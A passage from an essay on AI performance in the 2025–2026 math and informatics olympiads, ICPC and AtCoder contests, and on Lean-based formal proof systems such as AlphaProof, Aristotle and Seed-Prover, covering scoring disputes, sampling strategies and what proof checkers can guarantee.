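The 2025 scores had a mixed reception at the IMO. *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post by a volunteer who helped set and grade the problems, complains that one company announced its result within an hour of the students receiving their medals. At the dinner that followed, employees of another company approached graders with laptops and asked them to mark their model's solutions on the spot. OpenAI was the first to announce. Brown defended the company by saying it had waited until after the award ceremony, as a member of the IMO board had asked.

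The volunteer also objected to claims that the solutions had been "officially graded", which is how Google described its result. The volunteer argued in the post that consulting a few individual coordinators is very different from a procedure that everyone responsible for the marking has endorsed. But the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, publicly confirmed Google's 35 points and praised the clarity of the proofs.

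OpenAI had no such confirmation. Before the contest, Joseph Myers had noted in a discussion among users of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that the IMO's mark schemes are not public, so outside markers can't apply the same standard (Myers and Buzzard, 2025). This matters most for partial credit, because a complete and correct proof should get 7 points under any reasonable scheme. Both companies published their proofs, and people argued much more about whether the conditions matched those of the students than about whether the mathematics was right.

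Nobody outside the companies could answer that. The Sizzle, an Australian newsletter, quotes Dolinar as saying that the IMO could not validate the methods, the amount of computation, the absence of human involvement or whether the results were reproducible. Google's announcement includes a similar disclaimer. Small details in a prompt can make a large difference. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* gives the example of Problem 4, where the number 6 is central to the answer, so the coordinator would regard any prompt containing a 6 as cheating.

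The mathematician Terence Tao, a former IMO gold medallist, illustrated the problem with a hypothetical team of students. Their leader might put them in a machine where months pass during the four-and-a-half-hour session, let all six work together on each question, or submit only the best of their solutions. If the results were poor, the leader could withdraw the team without anyone knowing it had taken part. Tao argued that under such rules, students who would struggle to win bronze might reliably win gold.

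Most of this applies to the AI results. A system that made a thousand parallel attempts of four hours each would do 4,000 hours of work and still meet the time limit. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* similarly notes that some systems generate several solutions and submit the strongest, and that students who could do this would probably score higher too. The companies also chose whether to announce their results. According to SpaceDaily (2025), the IMO said only that firms had "privately tested" their models on the problems, so the number of failures is unknown.

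These are good reasons not to rank the models against the students, but they are weaker objections to the separation claim, which does not limit how much computation a model can use. Hidden human help would be a stronger objection, because a person who picks the right approach or proof has done part of the problem-solving.

### Full marks in Shanghai

At the 2026 IMO, held in Shanghai from 10 to 21 July, two Chinese companies claimed perfect scores. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), an AFP report, names them as Huawei, with a system called Celia, and the social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote), with a model called dots-note-3.0. Only 7 of the 666 students earned full marks. The gold threshold fell from 35 points in 2025 to 29, which suggests that the paper was harder for the students. A perfect score in 2026 is therefore better evidence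 of ability than solving five of the six problems was in 2025.

The rules were also stricter, according to Xiaohongshu. The companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit their solutions to the organisers within a set time. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) adds that the ban on human intervention covered hints, edits and choosing among several solutions. That would close some of the gaps on Tao's list. But the newspaper notes that neither company had published enough to compare model size, computation or the number of attempts.

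Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that Xiaohongshu's model was a test version and the lightest of a family of three, and that the company promised to release it openly "in the near future".

It is less clear how the large American developers' systems performed. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, tested four systems on the problems himself, from OpenAI, Anthropic, the start-up Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for each. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), citing unnamed analysts, says that AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude marked the solutions, and that only the Huawei and Xiaohongshu results went through the IMO's official process. Neither AFP nor Jurnalul mentions an official entry by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google in 2026, although AFP wrote while further announcements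 were still possible. Das's scores are plausible given what these companies' models had achieved by then, but they are weaker evidence than the two official results because a language model marking proofs can accept a wrong one.

### Problems that come with a guarantee

The official scores still come from an unusual kind of problem. The setters of an IMO question already have a solution, and they expect some students to find one in about an hour and a half. Anyone who recognises the format knows that an answer exists, that it needs no advanced theory and that the proof will fit on a few pages. This helps a good deal, because a solver can drop any approach that becomes too long or technical. In Problem 3 of 2025, the hardest that the systems solved that year, a divisibility condition holds for every pair of positive integers. Epoch AI observes that substituting prime numbers gets a solver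 most of the way to the solution. The obvious approach to an open problem has usually failed already, and the statement may be false.

Wei thought that models were better at problems that break down into many small steps than at those that need a leap of insight, such as hard combinatorics. His team's model also did better on problems from the Putnam competition for university students, which require more knowledge but allow less time per problem. He expected the Physics Olympiad to be harder than the IMO because it has an experimental section, which Hsu said would require solving robotics first.

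## Programming contests with an automatic judge

In a programming contest, contestants submit programs to a computer called the judge, which runs them on hidden test cases. A program has to produce the right output on every test within limits on time and memory. The judge returns its verdict during the contest, so a contestant can change the program and try again, whereas contestants at the Mathematical Olympiad learn the marks for their proofs after the exam.

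Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, summarise the rules of the two best-known contests. One is the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), where school students compete alone over two five-hour days. Each of the six problems is worth up to 100 points, divided among subtasks with different limits on the input. For example, a program that tries every possibility might earn the points for lists of 100 numbers but be too slow for lists of a million. Contestants may submit up to 50 times per problem, and their best result on each subtask counts.

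Scoring is stricter at the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where a program gets no credit unless it passes every test. Teams of three university students share one computer for five hours. They are ranked by the number of problems they solve, with ties broken by total time, which includes a 20-minute penalty for each failed submission on a problem the team later solves.

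A run in a contest with an automatic judge includes feedback from outside the model. The run is still bounded, because the organisers set the problems and the time limit. But a system that submits a program, reads the verdict and revises its work is more like a solver working in a loop than one that answers once.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt at a problem independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

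P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 500 independent attempts is correct is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. This helps only if something can recognise the correct program. The contest judge can, but the IOI's rules allow only 50 submissions per problem, and 50 programs drawn at random from the 500 contain a correct one only about 40% of the time. To do better, a system has to select the more promising programs itself before submitting them.

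The p in the formula is the success rate on a single problem. A model that always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the others also has an average success rate of 1%, but running it 500 times on each problem solves no more problems than running it once.

### From a hand-built strategy to a learned one

OpenAI entered the 2024 IOI with o1-ioi, a system it described in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). The model was a version of o1, the company's first reasoning model, trained further on programming with reinforcement learning. People designed most of the strategy for using it.

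The developers made a separate version of each problem for every subtask by deleting the information about the other subtasks, and they sampled 10,000 programs per subtask. To sort the programs without using up submissions, they had the model write generators of random test inputs and validators that checked whether an input obeyed the subtask's rules. The system kept an input if at least 75% of the validators accepted it. It then ran every program on 256 of these inputs and grouped programs whose outputs matched on all of them, which did not require knowing the right outputs. Where each input has only one right answer, all the correct programs fall into the same group, so a single submission can test hundreds of programs.

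The system ranked the groups with a learned scoring function and marked programs down for errors on the generated inputs or public examples. A group also lost points each time the system submitted a program from it. The developers tuned these penalties by simulating earlier IOIs. During the contest, the system rotated among the subtasks, starting with the hardest. Once it had solved an easy subtask, it could discard any candidate for a harder one that gave different answers from the accepted program on easy inputs.

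OpenAI later tested o3, the successor to o1, on the same six problems with a much simpler procedure. OpenAI gave o3 the whole problem, sampled 1,024 programs and submitted the 50 that took the most computation to generate.

| System and choice of programs | Submissions allowed per problem | Points out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, random choice | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, hand-built strategy | 50 | 213 |
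| o1-ioi, no selection | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3, most computation | 50 | 395.64 |

o1-ioi scored 213 points in the live contest, which put it in the 49th percentile. A gold medal required about 360. The model had already written programs good enough for gold, but the hand-built strategy for choosing which ones to submit closed only about a quarter of the gap between the scores for random choice and unlimited submission. OpenAI's o3 passed the gold threshold under the ordinary submission limit.

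Part of the explanation is that o3 checked its own work. It often wrote a second program that was slow but simple enough to trust, and compared its outputs with those of the fast program on small inputs. OpenAI had not programmed this routine and attributes it to reinforcement learning. The routine resembles the testing that OpenAI's engineers had built around o1-ioi, and it is the main evidence that strategy moved from the scaffold into the model.

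The comparison is limited because o3 was tested after the contest, had received much more training, and still relied on outside software to draw a thousand samples and pick 50. In a separate test on past Codeforces contests, o3 also relied on a learned scoring function to rank its programs. That test still shows how much the strategy and the new model each contributed. On the site's rating scale, the full hand-built strategy raised o1-ioi's score from 1807 to 2214, while o3 scored 2724.

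OpenAI's results for each Codeforces problem also show where sampling and selection fail. The company generated 1,162 programs with o3 for each of 102 problems and allowed ten submissions per problem. The system solved 73. For one of these, only six of the 1,162 programs were correct, so ten random picks would have included a correct one about 5% of the time, but the ranking put one first. For six of the unsolved problems, the model had written between one and seven correct programs, but the ranking selected none of them. For the other 23, it had written no correct programs. The model may still have been able to solve some of those, since even if each program had a 0.1% chance of being correct, all 1,162 would fail 31% of the time. A developer can distinguish such a problem from a hopeless one only by generating more programs.

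### The IOI and ICPC in 2025

A year after o1-ioi, OpenAI entered the IOI's online track with an ensemble of general models, none of them trained specially for the contest. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025) reports that the system placed sixth against 330 human contestants, under the same limits on time and submissions. The article also notes that OpenAI had replaced its earlier, elaborate pipeline with a light scaffold for choosing answers. OpenAI's percentile rose from the 49th to the 98th.

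At the ICPC World Finals that September, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted by Willison (2025), said the system chose its own submissions "with no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever". It solved 11 problems on the first submission and the hardest on the ninth. The eight failed submissions would have given a human team 160 penalty minutes but not lowered its rank, since no other team solved 12. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025), an official ICPC judge evaluated the system's programs in parallel with the students' programs.

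Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 of the 12 problems at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals. One of these was Problem C, an optimization task that no university team solved (Breuer, 2025, *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*).

OpenAI's system solved eleven problems with its first submission to each, so it hardly needed the judge's feedback on them. It had already separated good programs from bad ones itself. The number of candidates it wrote and rejected beforehand is unknown, so the result is better evidence that it selects programs reliably than that each attempt is likely to succeed.

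### AtCoder and problems without a perfect answer

The Japanese site AtCoder invites about a dozen of the world's best competitive programmers to its World Tour Finals. In the heuristic division, contestants write programs for an optimization problem whose best solution nobody knows. The judge scores each program, and contestants can keep raising their scores until time runs out. An AI system can keep its best program so far and try to improve it, which is also the basis of evolutionary code search.

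At the 2025 final, an OpenAI model worked on such a problem for ten hours without human help and led for much of that time. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho who once worked at OpenAI, overtook it to win, and said he was "barely alive" by the end. GovTech's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions* (2025) gives the final scores as about 1.81 trillion points for Dębiak and 1.65 trillion for the model, a margin of 9.5%. The model finished ahead of the other human finalists.

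A few months later, in a smaller AtCoder heuristic contest, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI beat 804 human participants in four hours. The agent was a scaffold that called models from OpenAI and Google. Aliyeva (2026), in *AI defeats all programmers at international tournament*, puts the cost at roughly $1,300. The task simulated a production process. The agent's program assigned value to production capacity it had not yet used, which helped it avoid plans that looked good early on but could not be improved further. Sakana AI says this approach beat the problem setters' intended solution.

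OpenAI returned to the World Tour Finals in 2026 and won both divisions. The organisers had picked a heuristic problem they expected to suit humans, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score. In the algorithm division, where programs must give exact answers, the system solved all five problems for 8,300 points. The runner-up had 4,300, and two of the problems were not solved by any human.

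The system solved three of the problems quickly and struggled with the other two. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) describes repeated failures on both before the system solved one after about three hours and the other later. Dębiak observed that AI used to be helpless if it didn't find a solution quickly, but no longer was. Soares associates this kind of recovery with wanting. Here the system kept recovering for hours in pursuit of a goal that the organisers had set and that ended with the contest.

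These finals are also unusually good evidence because they were public exhibition matches, so OpenAI could not have kept its 2025 defeat quiet.

### How much strategy is left in the scaffold

OpenAI's progress suggests that hand-built strategies become less useful as models improve. A system that Nvidia ran at the 2026 IOI complicates this, because it relied heavily on its scaffold.

Ficek and colleagues fine-tuned a large Nvidia model, Ultra-CC, on solutions written by a stronger model from another company. On the 2025 IOI problems, single attempts by an early version earned 304 points on average, below the gold threshold of 438.3. The researchers then added a procedure called GenCorrect. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs, and the scaffold submits ten that differ from one another as much as possible. The next prompt contains the best score so far on each subtask and three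 earlier programs. Five rounds, which use up the 50 allowed submissions, raised the average to 502.

Submitting 200 separate attempts at every problem would have earned about the same, 505 points. GenCorrect used a quarter as many submissions, although it generated up to five times as many programs. It helped much less on the ICPC problems, where the average number solved rose from 9.0 to 9.6 and then stopped rising. Ficek and colleagues suggest that a bare pass or fail gives the model too little information. A score for each subtask can show, for example, that a program is correct but too slow for large inputs.

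For the 2026 contest, Nvidia also compressed the model so that it ran 3.7 times as fast. The compressed version earned fewer points per attempt, 52.8% of the total on the 2025 problems instead of 59.4%, but on a hard problem the extra attempts can more than make up for this. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts produce at least one success 63% of the time, while 370 attempts with a 0.9% chance do so 96% of the time. In the last round the system wrote 1,000 programs per problem and ranked them using test generators and validators that the model had written, much as OpenAI had done in 2024.

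Nvidia's system scored 535.4 points. The human champion, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27 (People's Daily, *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad*, 2026). Nvidia ran the system during the contest, before the problems were public, but the run was unofficial and the IOI did not supervise it. The system used up to 760 processors at once, so Ficek and colleagues do not present the result as a comparison on equal resources. They later ran the standard version of GenCorrect five times on the same problems and got scores from 495.0 to 545.8, so at least one run would have fallen just short of Xu's score.

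The lesson from o3 therefore holds only in part. Even Nvidia's scaffold gave the model all the subtasks and let it choose which to work on, which greatly reduced the number of programs needed. OpenAI's engineers had made that choice by hand for o1-ioi. Models have taken over much of the planning and checking within an attempt, but software outside the model still often determines how many attempts to make, which to submit and what to carry into the next round.

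The shift bears on the separation claim because it lets the model choose more of the means to an end without giving it any influence over the end itself.

### What the judge cannot test

Contest problems come with exact requirements, which specify the form of the input, its maximum size and what counts as a correct output. By contrast, a company that wants to remove duplicates from its customer list must first decide whether two entries for J. Smith at the same address refer to one customer or to a father and son. A hidden test cannot check how a program handles those entries until someone has made that decision, and often the programmer has to notice that it needs to be made.

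OpenAI also tested its models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, which are closer to a programmer's job than contest puzzles. Its o3 model scored 22.8% higher than o1, which is evidence that the gains extend beyond contests. People had screened the issues for vague descriptions and for tests that rejected correct solutions. This made automatic marking fairer, but it also removed some of the vagueness that makes ordinary software work hard.

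Wrong submissions also do little harm in a contest. The 50th attempt at an IOI problem can earn full marks after 49 rejections, whereas a faulty payment program may charge thousands of customers before anyone notices. Repeated sampling is safe only where a system can test its programs before they have any effect.

Nobody has to maintain a contest program either. It can be unreadable, and it can fail on inputs the tests miss, as long as it passes once. In a business, other people may have to change the program for years as laws, customers and connected software change. A contest judge gives no credit for a design that makes those changes easy, because it checks only the program's current output.

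Finally, contestants don't choose what to work on. At most, they decide how to divide their time among a handful of problems, and a system with enough processors can avoid even that decision by attempting all of them at once.

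## Formal proof search, from AlphaProof to Lean-checked gold

In a programming contest, the judge runs each program on a limited set of inputs, so a faulty program can pass. A proof has to cover every case, often infinitely many, and at the Mathematical Olympiad a human grader decides whether it does. A computer can do the grader's job if the author writes the theorem and proof in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that checks every step.

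### A small proof in Lean

Suppose it is raining, and today is Saturday or Sunday. Then either it is raining and today is Saturday, or it is raining and today is Sunday. With P, Q and R standing for the three facts, the theorem and its proof look like this in Lean:

```
theorem toy (P Q R : Prop) (hP : P) (h : Q ∨ R) :
    (P ∧ Q) ∨ (P ∧ R) := by
  cases h with
  | inl hQ => exact Or.inl ⟨hP, hQ⟩
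  | inr hR => exact Or.inr ⟨hP, hR⟩
```

Here ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The first two lines state the theorem. The label `hP` stands for a proof of P, `h` stands for a proof that Q or R is true, and the formula after the colon is the goal. The lines after `by` contain tactics, which are commands that change the proof state. The proof state lists the remaining goals and the facts available for each.

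The tactic `cases h` splits the goal into two, one with Q available as a fact and the other with R. The first `exact` combines P with Q to prove the left half of the "or", which closes the first goal. The last line proves the right half from P and R. No goals remain, so Lean accepts the proof. Lean would reject it if the last line also used `Or.inl`, because the left half needs Q and only R is available there. Leaving out the last line would also fail, because the proof would cover only Saturday and the second goal would remain open.

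Authors can write `sorry` in place of a part they haven't proved yet. Lean then checks the rest and gives a warning. This is useful for outlining a long proof, but a file that contains `sorry` does not prove its theorem.

Other tactics are much more powerful. For example, `linarith` searches for a way to combine known inequalities into the one the author needs. Authors can also draw on Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems. Every tactic has to produce a complete proof in Lean's basic logic, which a small core program called the kernel then checks. A mistake in a tactic can make a proof fail, but it can't make the kernel accept a wrong proof.

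### A search that has to close every branch

A program can look for proofs by trying tactics, much as a chess program tries moves. Each tactic leads from one proof state to others, so the possibilities form a tree with the theorem at its root. *Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) explains that the search needs only one tactic that works to prove a state, but if that tactic leaves several goals, the search has to prove all of them.

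Aristotle, built by the company Harmonic, picks the most promising tactic, judged by the chance of proving every goal it leaves. For example, a tactic might leave two goals, one with a 95% chance of being proved and the other with a 10% chance. If these chances are independent, the tactic succeeds only 9.5% of the time, so a tactic that leaves a single goal with a 30% chance is a better choice. After picking a tactic, Aristotle works on the hardest goal first, so it spends no time on the easier ones if the hardest is impossible. It can also try to disprove a goal and drop the branch if it succeeds.

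### How AlphaProof learned to prove theorems

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was the first system to reach a medal standard at the IMO with this kind of search, helped by a separate program for geometry. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes a design modelled on AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. At each proof state, a neural network proposes tactics and estimates how much of the proof remains. The program tries the tactics in Lean, continues from the most promising new states and repeats the process. When a tactic splits the proof into several parts, AlphaProof rates the split by its hardest part, according to *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a post by co-author Julian Schrittwieser. The network has only about 3 billion weights, which is small for a language model,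 but a single search can call it thousands of times.

People have written far less mathematics in Lean than in English. For the first stage of training on Lean, the developers had about 300,000 examples from Mathlib, each pairing a proof state with the next tactic. For more practice material, they trained a version of Gemini to translate problems from English into Lean. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) mentions about one million original problems, and Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the paper, gives a figure of 80 million formal statements, probably because the translator wrote many versions of each problem.

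Some of these translations were bound to be wrong, but a mistranslated problem can still be useful in training because the system can try to prove or disprove it, and Lean can check either result. AlphaProof tried to disprove the statement in half of its attempts. Each verified proof became training data, so the network got better at proposing tactics and could solve harder problems.

The developers also steered AlphaProof towards problems it could still learn from. In Hubert and colleagues' published settings, a statement it had fully proved got a thousandth of the weight of an "interesting" one, and a disproved statement got none. The search budget for a statement started at 250 steps and grew by 17% after each failure, up to a maximum of 16,000.

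### Training on the problem at hand

For the hardest problems, the team added test-time reinforcement learning. AlphaProof generated millions of variants of the target problem and trained on them while still trying to solve the original, so its weights changed during the run, unlike those of most models.

Problem 1 of the 2024 IMO shows how an easier variant can help. Contestants had to find all real numbers α for which ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive whole number n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number. An easier variant would assume that α is a whole number. The rounding then has no effect, so the sum is αn(n + 1)/2. For n = 2 this is 3α, which is even only if α is even. If α is even, α/2 is a whole number, so the sum is a multiple of n for every n. The even numbers are also the answer to the full problem, so a system that has proved the variant only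 has to rule out values of α that aren't whole numbers.

In test-time training, the budget started at 125 steps and doubled after each failure, so it would have reached 16,000 steps after seven failures. In the main training, reaching 16,000 took 27 failures. Doubling makes sense when a system has days to solve a single problem.

### Silver at the 2024 olympiad

People translated the six problems of the 2024 IMO into formal language by hand. Four asked for an answer as well as a proof, and a formal statement has to include the answer. Wieser's *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), a forum thread opened by one of the paper's co-authors, quotes the paper's explanation of how the team handled this. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general language model that could run Python programs, produced hundreds of candidate answers, including the correct one for all four problems. AlphaProof then tried to prove or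 disprove the candidates. On Problem 1, for example, "all whole numbers" is easy to rule out, because α = 1 and n = 2 give 1 + 2 = 3, which is not a multiple of 2.

AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest in the contest, which only five students solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days for the others. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the proofs by the IMO's rules and gave them 28 points, one short of the gold threshold. Gowers said that one non-obvious construction was well beyond what he had thought possible at the time.

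AlphaGeometry 2 also combines a language model with exact reasoning, but it does not use Lean. A fast program applies the rules of geometry to a diagram and works out everything that follows. If the results don't include the fact to be proved, the language model suggests an extra point or line, and the program runs again on the larger diagram. In Problem 4, AlphaGeometry 2 added a point E that made a right angle with two corners of a triangle. This created many pairs of similar triangles, from which the proof followed. The system needed 19 seconds once it had the formal version of the problem.

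### What more computation achieved

Hubert and colleagues also tested AlphaProof on past IMO problems with very different amounts of computation, measured in TPU-days. A TPU is a chip that Google designed for AI, and 500 TPU-days could mean 500 chips working for one day.

| Computation per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
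| 12 TPU-hours | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 TPU-days, with test-time training | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 TPU-days, with test-time training | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

The difference in results between 12 TPU-hours and 50 TPU-days can't all be due to test-time training, because the system also had 100 times as much computation. The largest budget is 360,000 times the smallest but did not double the success rate in combinatorics, so AlphaProof's two failures in 2024, both on combinatorics problems, were not accidental.

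Combinatorics problems often introduce their own objects and rules, and Mathlib has few theorems about them. Steps that are obvious in a drawing can also take a lot of work to prove in Lean. When a system fails to find a formal proof, the reason may therefore be more that the proof is laborious to write than that it is hard to see why the theorem is true. ByteDance researchers found that some of the hardest problems in one set of school contest questions were fairly easy to reason about in English.

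### Lean-checked gold in 2025

The best-known gold-level results of 2025 came from systems that wrote their proofs in English, but two systems also produced formal proofs of the first five problems.

Aristotle combines the two approaches. It first writes a proof in English, breaks it into small statements called lemmas, and translates these into Lean. If Lean reports errors in the translations, the model corrects them. The tree search then tries to prove the lemmas and use them to prove the theorem. If it fails, the model writes new lemmas based on which ones the search has proved, either to fill in smaller steps or to try another approach.

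Aristotle can correct errors in an English draft while turning it into Lean. It did so for Problem 4, which concerned sequences of whole numbers, after confusing a sequence that falls at every step with one that falls at some step. For Problem 1, which is about covering points with lines, it found an algebraic proof based on rearrangements that leave no item in its original place. This proof avoided an obvious geometric fact that is awkward to state in Lean.

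Aristotle used a much larger model than AlphaProof, with more than 200 billion weights, and ran many copies of the whole procedure in parallel. It also trained during the run on records of its own attempts at the problem and its lemmas. People translated the problem statements by hand, and a separate program solved the geometry problem outside Lean. Harmonic's *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad* reports the company's own score, based on formal verification instead of human marking. Harmonic's technical report does not give a running time.

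ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, took part by official invitation. Its system, Seed-Prover, writes whole proofs instead of choosing one tactic at a time. ByteDance's Seed AI4Math team trained it to prove lemmas first and to revise its work in response to Lean's error messages (*Seed-Prover*, 2025). One problem from 2022 had taken the system 8,192 attempts without revisions, but it needed at most 16 attempts when it could revise each one up to 16 times.

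For the most difficult problems, Seed-Prover starts by writing about 5,000 conjectures that are not tied to a particular proof, such as that an unknown function never takes the same value twice. It tries to prove or disprove each one. Over several days it collects thousands of proved facts, then selects a few hundred for the main proof. The researchers found that the crucial facts were often ones it had succeeded in proving on only a few attempts.

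The official score was 30 points, a silver medal. ByteDance Seed (2025) reports that the system solved four problems within the three days allowed and earned 2 of the 7 points on Problem 1 for a correct construction. The full formal proof of Problem 1 took four more days and ran to 4,000 lines, though the argument that shrinks the triangle of points one row at a time fits in a paragraph of English. ByteDance correctly claims to have solved five problems, but the system would not have won gold under the contest's deadline.

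### Faster provers and longer proofs

ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover 1.5* (2025), published in December, reports that a new version proved the same five problems in 16.5 hours. Solutions had been public for months by then, so the result is better evidence of the system's speed than of how it would perform in a contest. The technical report, *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), explains that systems consult Lean too often if they do so after every tactic, and too rarely if they wait until they have written a whole proof. The new system submits one lemma at a time and keeps those that Lean accepts. It can also search Mathlib and run Python programs.

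Seed Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam contest within nine hours. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12. AxiomProver also proved Fel's conjecture, a previously open research problem about sets of whole numbers. A mathematician guided a system over ten days to produce another result, in mathematical physics.

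Research papers are harder to formalize than contest solutions. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system of the same name and compares it with Aristotle at formalizing the main theorems of two papers on problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Aristotle worked on one paper for more than 40 hours and wrote 751 lines, but left the two deepest steps unproved, marked `sorry`. After more than 24 hours on the other, it returned a file whose only theorem was unproved. LeanMarathon completed both, in 8,513 and 3,988 lines. Its scaffold mattered a great deal, since an earlier version had stalled with 26 gaps in a file of almost 13,000 lines.

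The comparison comes from the developers of the winning system, and it tests formalizing known proofs, not discovering new ones. Still, Aristotle made its failure easy to see by marking the gaps in the file and describing them in its report, whereas a flawed proof in English may show no sign of where it goes wrong.

### Planning inside a proof state

These systems do much of what people associate with agents. They divide a goal into smaller goals, recover from failure and choose what to practise, and AlphaProof and Aristotle also train on their own work during a run. Gwern argued that choices of this kind make agents more intelligent than tools. But a person gives AlphaProof the theorem to prove. It trains on variants of that theorem only to prove it, and has no further goal once it succeeds.

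AlphaProof's range of actions is also unusually narrow. Its plans are lists of tactics, and a tactic changes only the proof state. Bostrom worried that a powerful search might find a plan that begins with acquiring more computing power. No ordinary sequence of tactics does this, so a better search would not find such a plan.

This limit depends on the software around the model. Lean is a general programming language that can in principle do more than mathematics, so developers have to restrict the commands they allow. Each new tool, such as Python in Seed Prover 1.5, also widens the range of possible actions. A person can narrow that range by choosing what the system has to prove. In *Machine-Verifying Toom-Cook Multiplication with Integer Evaluation Points* (2026), a project to verify a fast method for multiplying large numbers, Aristotle filled in the missing proofs of given lemmas and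 left the rest of the code unchanged.

Even during a three-day run, AlphaProof's network learned from many separate proof attempts, each checked by Lean. In Carlsmith's terms, the run consisted of many short episodes, and the reward did not require a goal that extended beyond them.

AlphaProof and its successors are therefore strong evidence for the existence claim, because they plan for days and solve problems that defeat most gifted students, yet don't choose their own aims. They are weaker evidence for sufficiency, because a biologist has no equivalent of the proof state, in which a program can try every step and learn at once whether it is valid.

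### What a proof checker can and cannot guarantee

Anyone can check a Lean proof without trusting the system that wrote it, just as anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 without knowing how someone found the two factors. The system may be unreliable or even deceptive, but Lean's kernel checks only the proof. This matters for AlphaProof, whose proofs can be almost unreadable. Some of them use `and` as a variable name and write the number 1 as `01`.

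A reliable checker also lets developers run millions of attempts without accepting wrong proofs. When a solver rarely succeeds, a judge that makes even occasional mistakes can accept more wrong proofs than correct ones. Developers can also use the checker's verdict as a training reward, with less risk of reward hacking than with a neural network as the judge.

For the check to be valid, the file must not contain `sorry` or add its own assumptions. Lean has a command that lists the assumptions behind a theorem. The software that reports the verdict must also be reliable. A proof may also need the version of Lean it was written for. In the forum thread on AlphaProof, the mathematician Timothy Chow described getting an error from a proof he had copied from the paper, because one of the tactics had since changed.

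The more serious limitation is that Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, not whether that statement expresses the intended claim. Suppose someone wants to prove that a company's balance, its income minus its spending, never falls below zero. If they use natural numbers, Lean's subtraction stops at zero, so an income of 3 and spending of 5 give a balance of 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof of the theorem even if the company spends more than it earns.

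"Find all" problems have a similar weakness. If a system is allowed to fill in the answer to Problem 1 of 2024, it can write "the set of all α with the required property". Lean will confirm that this set is correct, but any human grader would give it no points.

A search for disproofs can catch mistakes that make a statement false. Aristotle found four exercises in Terence Tao's Lean-based analysis textbook that were false as written, and gave a counterexample for each. But the search doesn't catch a true statement that differs from the intended one, such as the theorem about the company's balance. This is why the companies had people translate the olympiad problems, even though their systems translated lemmas and training problems automatically. *LEAP* (2026), which presents another formal mathematics system, likewise thanks four people for writing the Lean statements of its olympiad test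 set.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that when an AI translates a finished proof into Lean, a successful check may offer no confidence in the original argument, because the AI may have changed its meaning. One of their examples is OpenAI's announced proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. They say the Lean proof does not match the one in ordinary language. They also argue that guaranteeing a faithful translation is harder than determining whether any given program will eventually stop (the halting problem), which no program can do in general. Such a result rules out a guarantee for every text, but it does not show how often translations go wrong in practice.

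If Lean accepts a proof and the formal statement is the intended one, the theorem is true even when the accompanying English proof is wrong. But a mathematician who wants to use the English argument in further work still has to check it separately.

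## Fixed-budget tests on research-level problems

A proof checker can confirm that a proof is correct, but it doesn't show which problems the same system failed to solve. To find that out, someone outside the company has to choose the problems and the budget in advance and report every failure. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) quotes Terence Tao's complaint about the usual evidence: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Tao also noted that companies often leave out the cost and the amount of human help. The paper adds that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems.

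*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) presents a deliberately vague conjecture that "some AI tools will, at some expense, and with some level of human supervision" succeed at some research tasks at some rate. A fixed-budget test replaces each "some" with a number or a rule.

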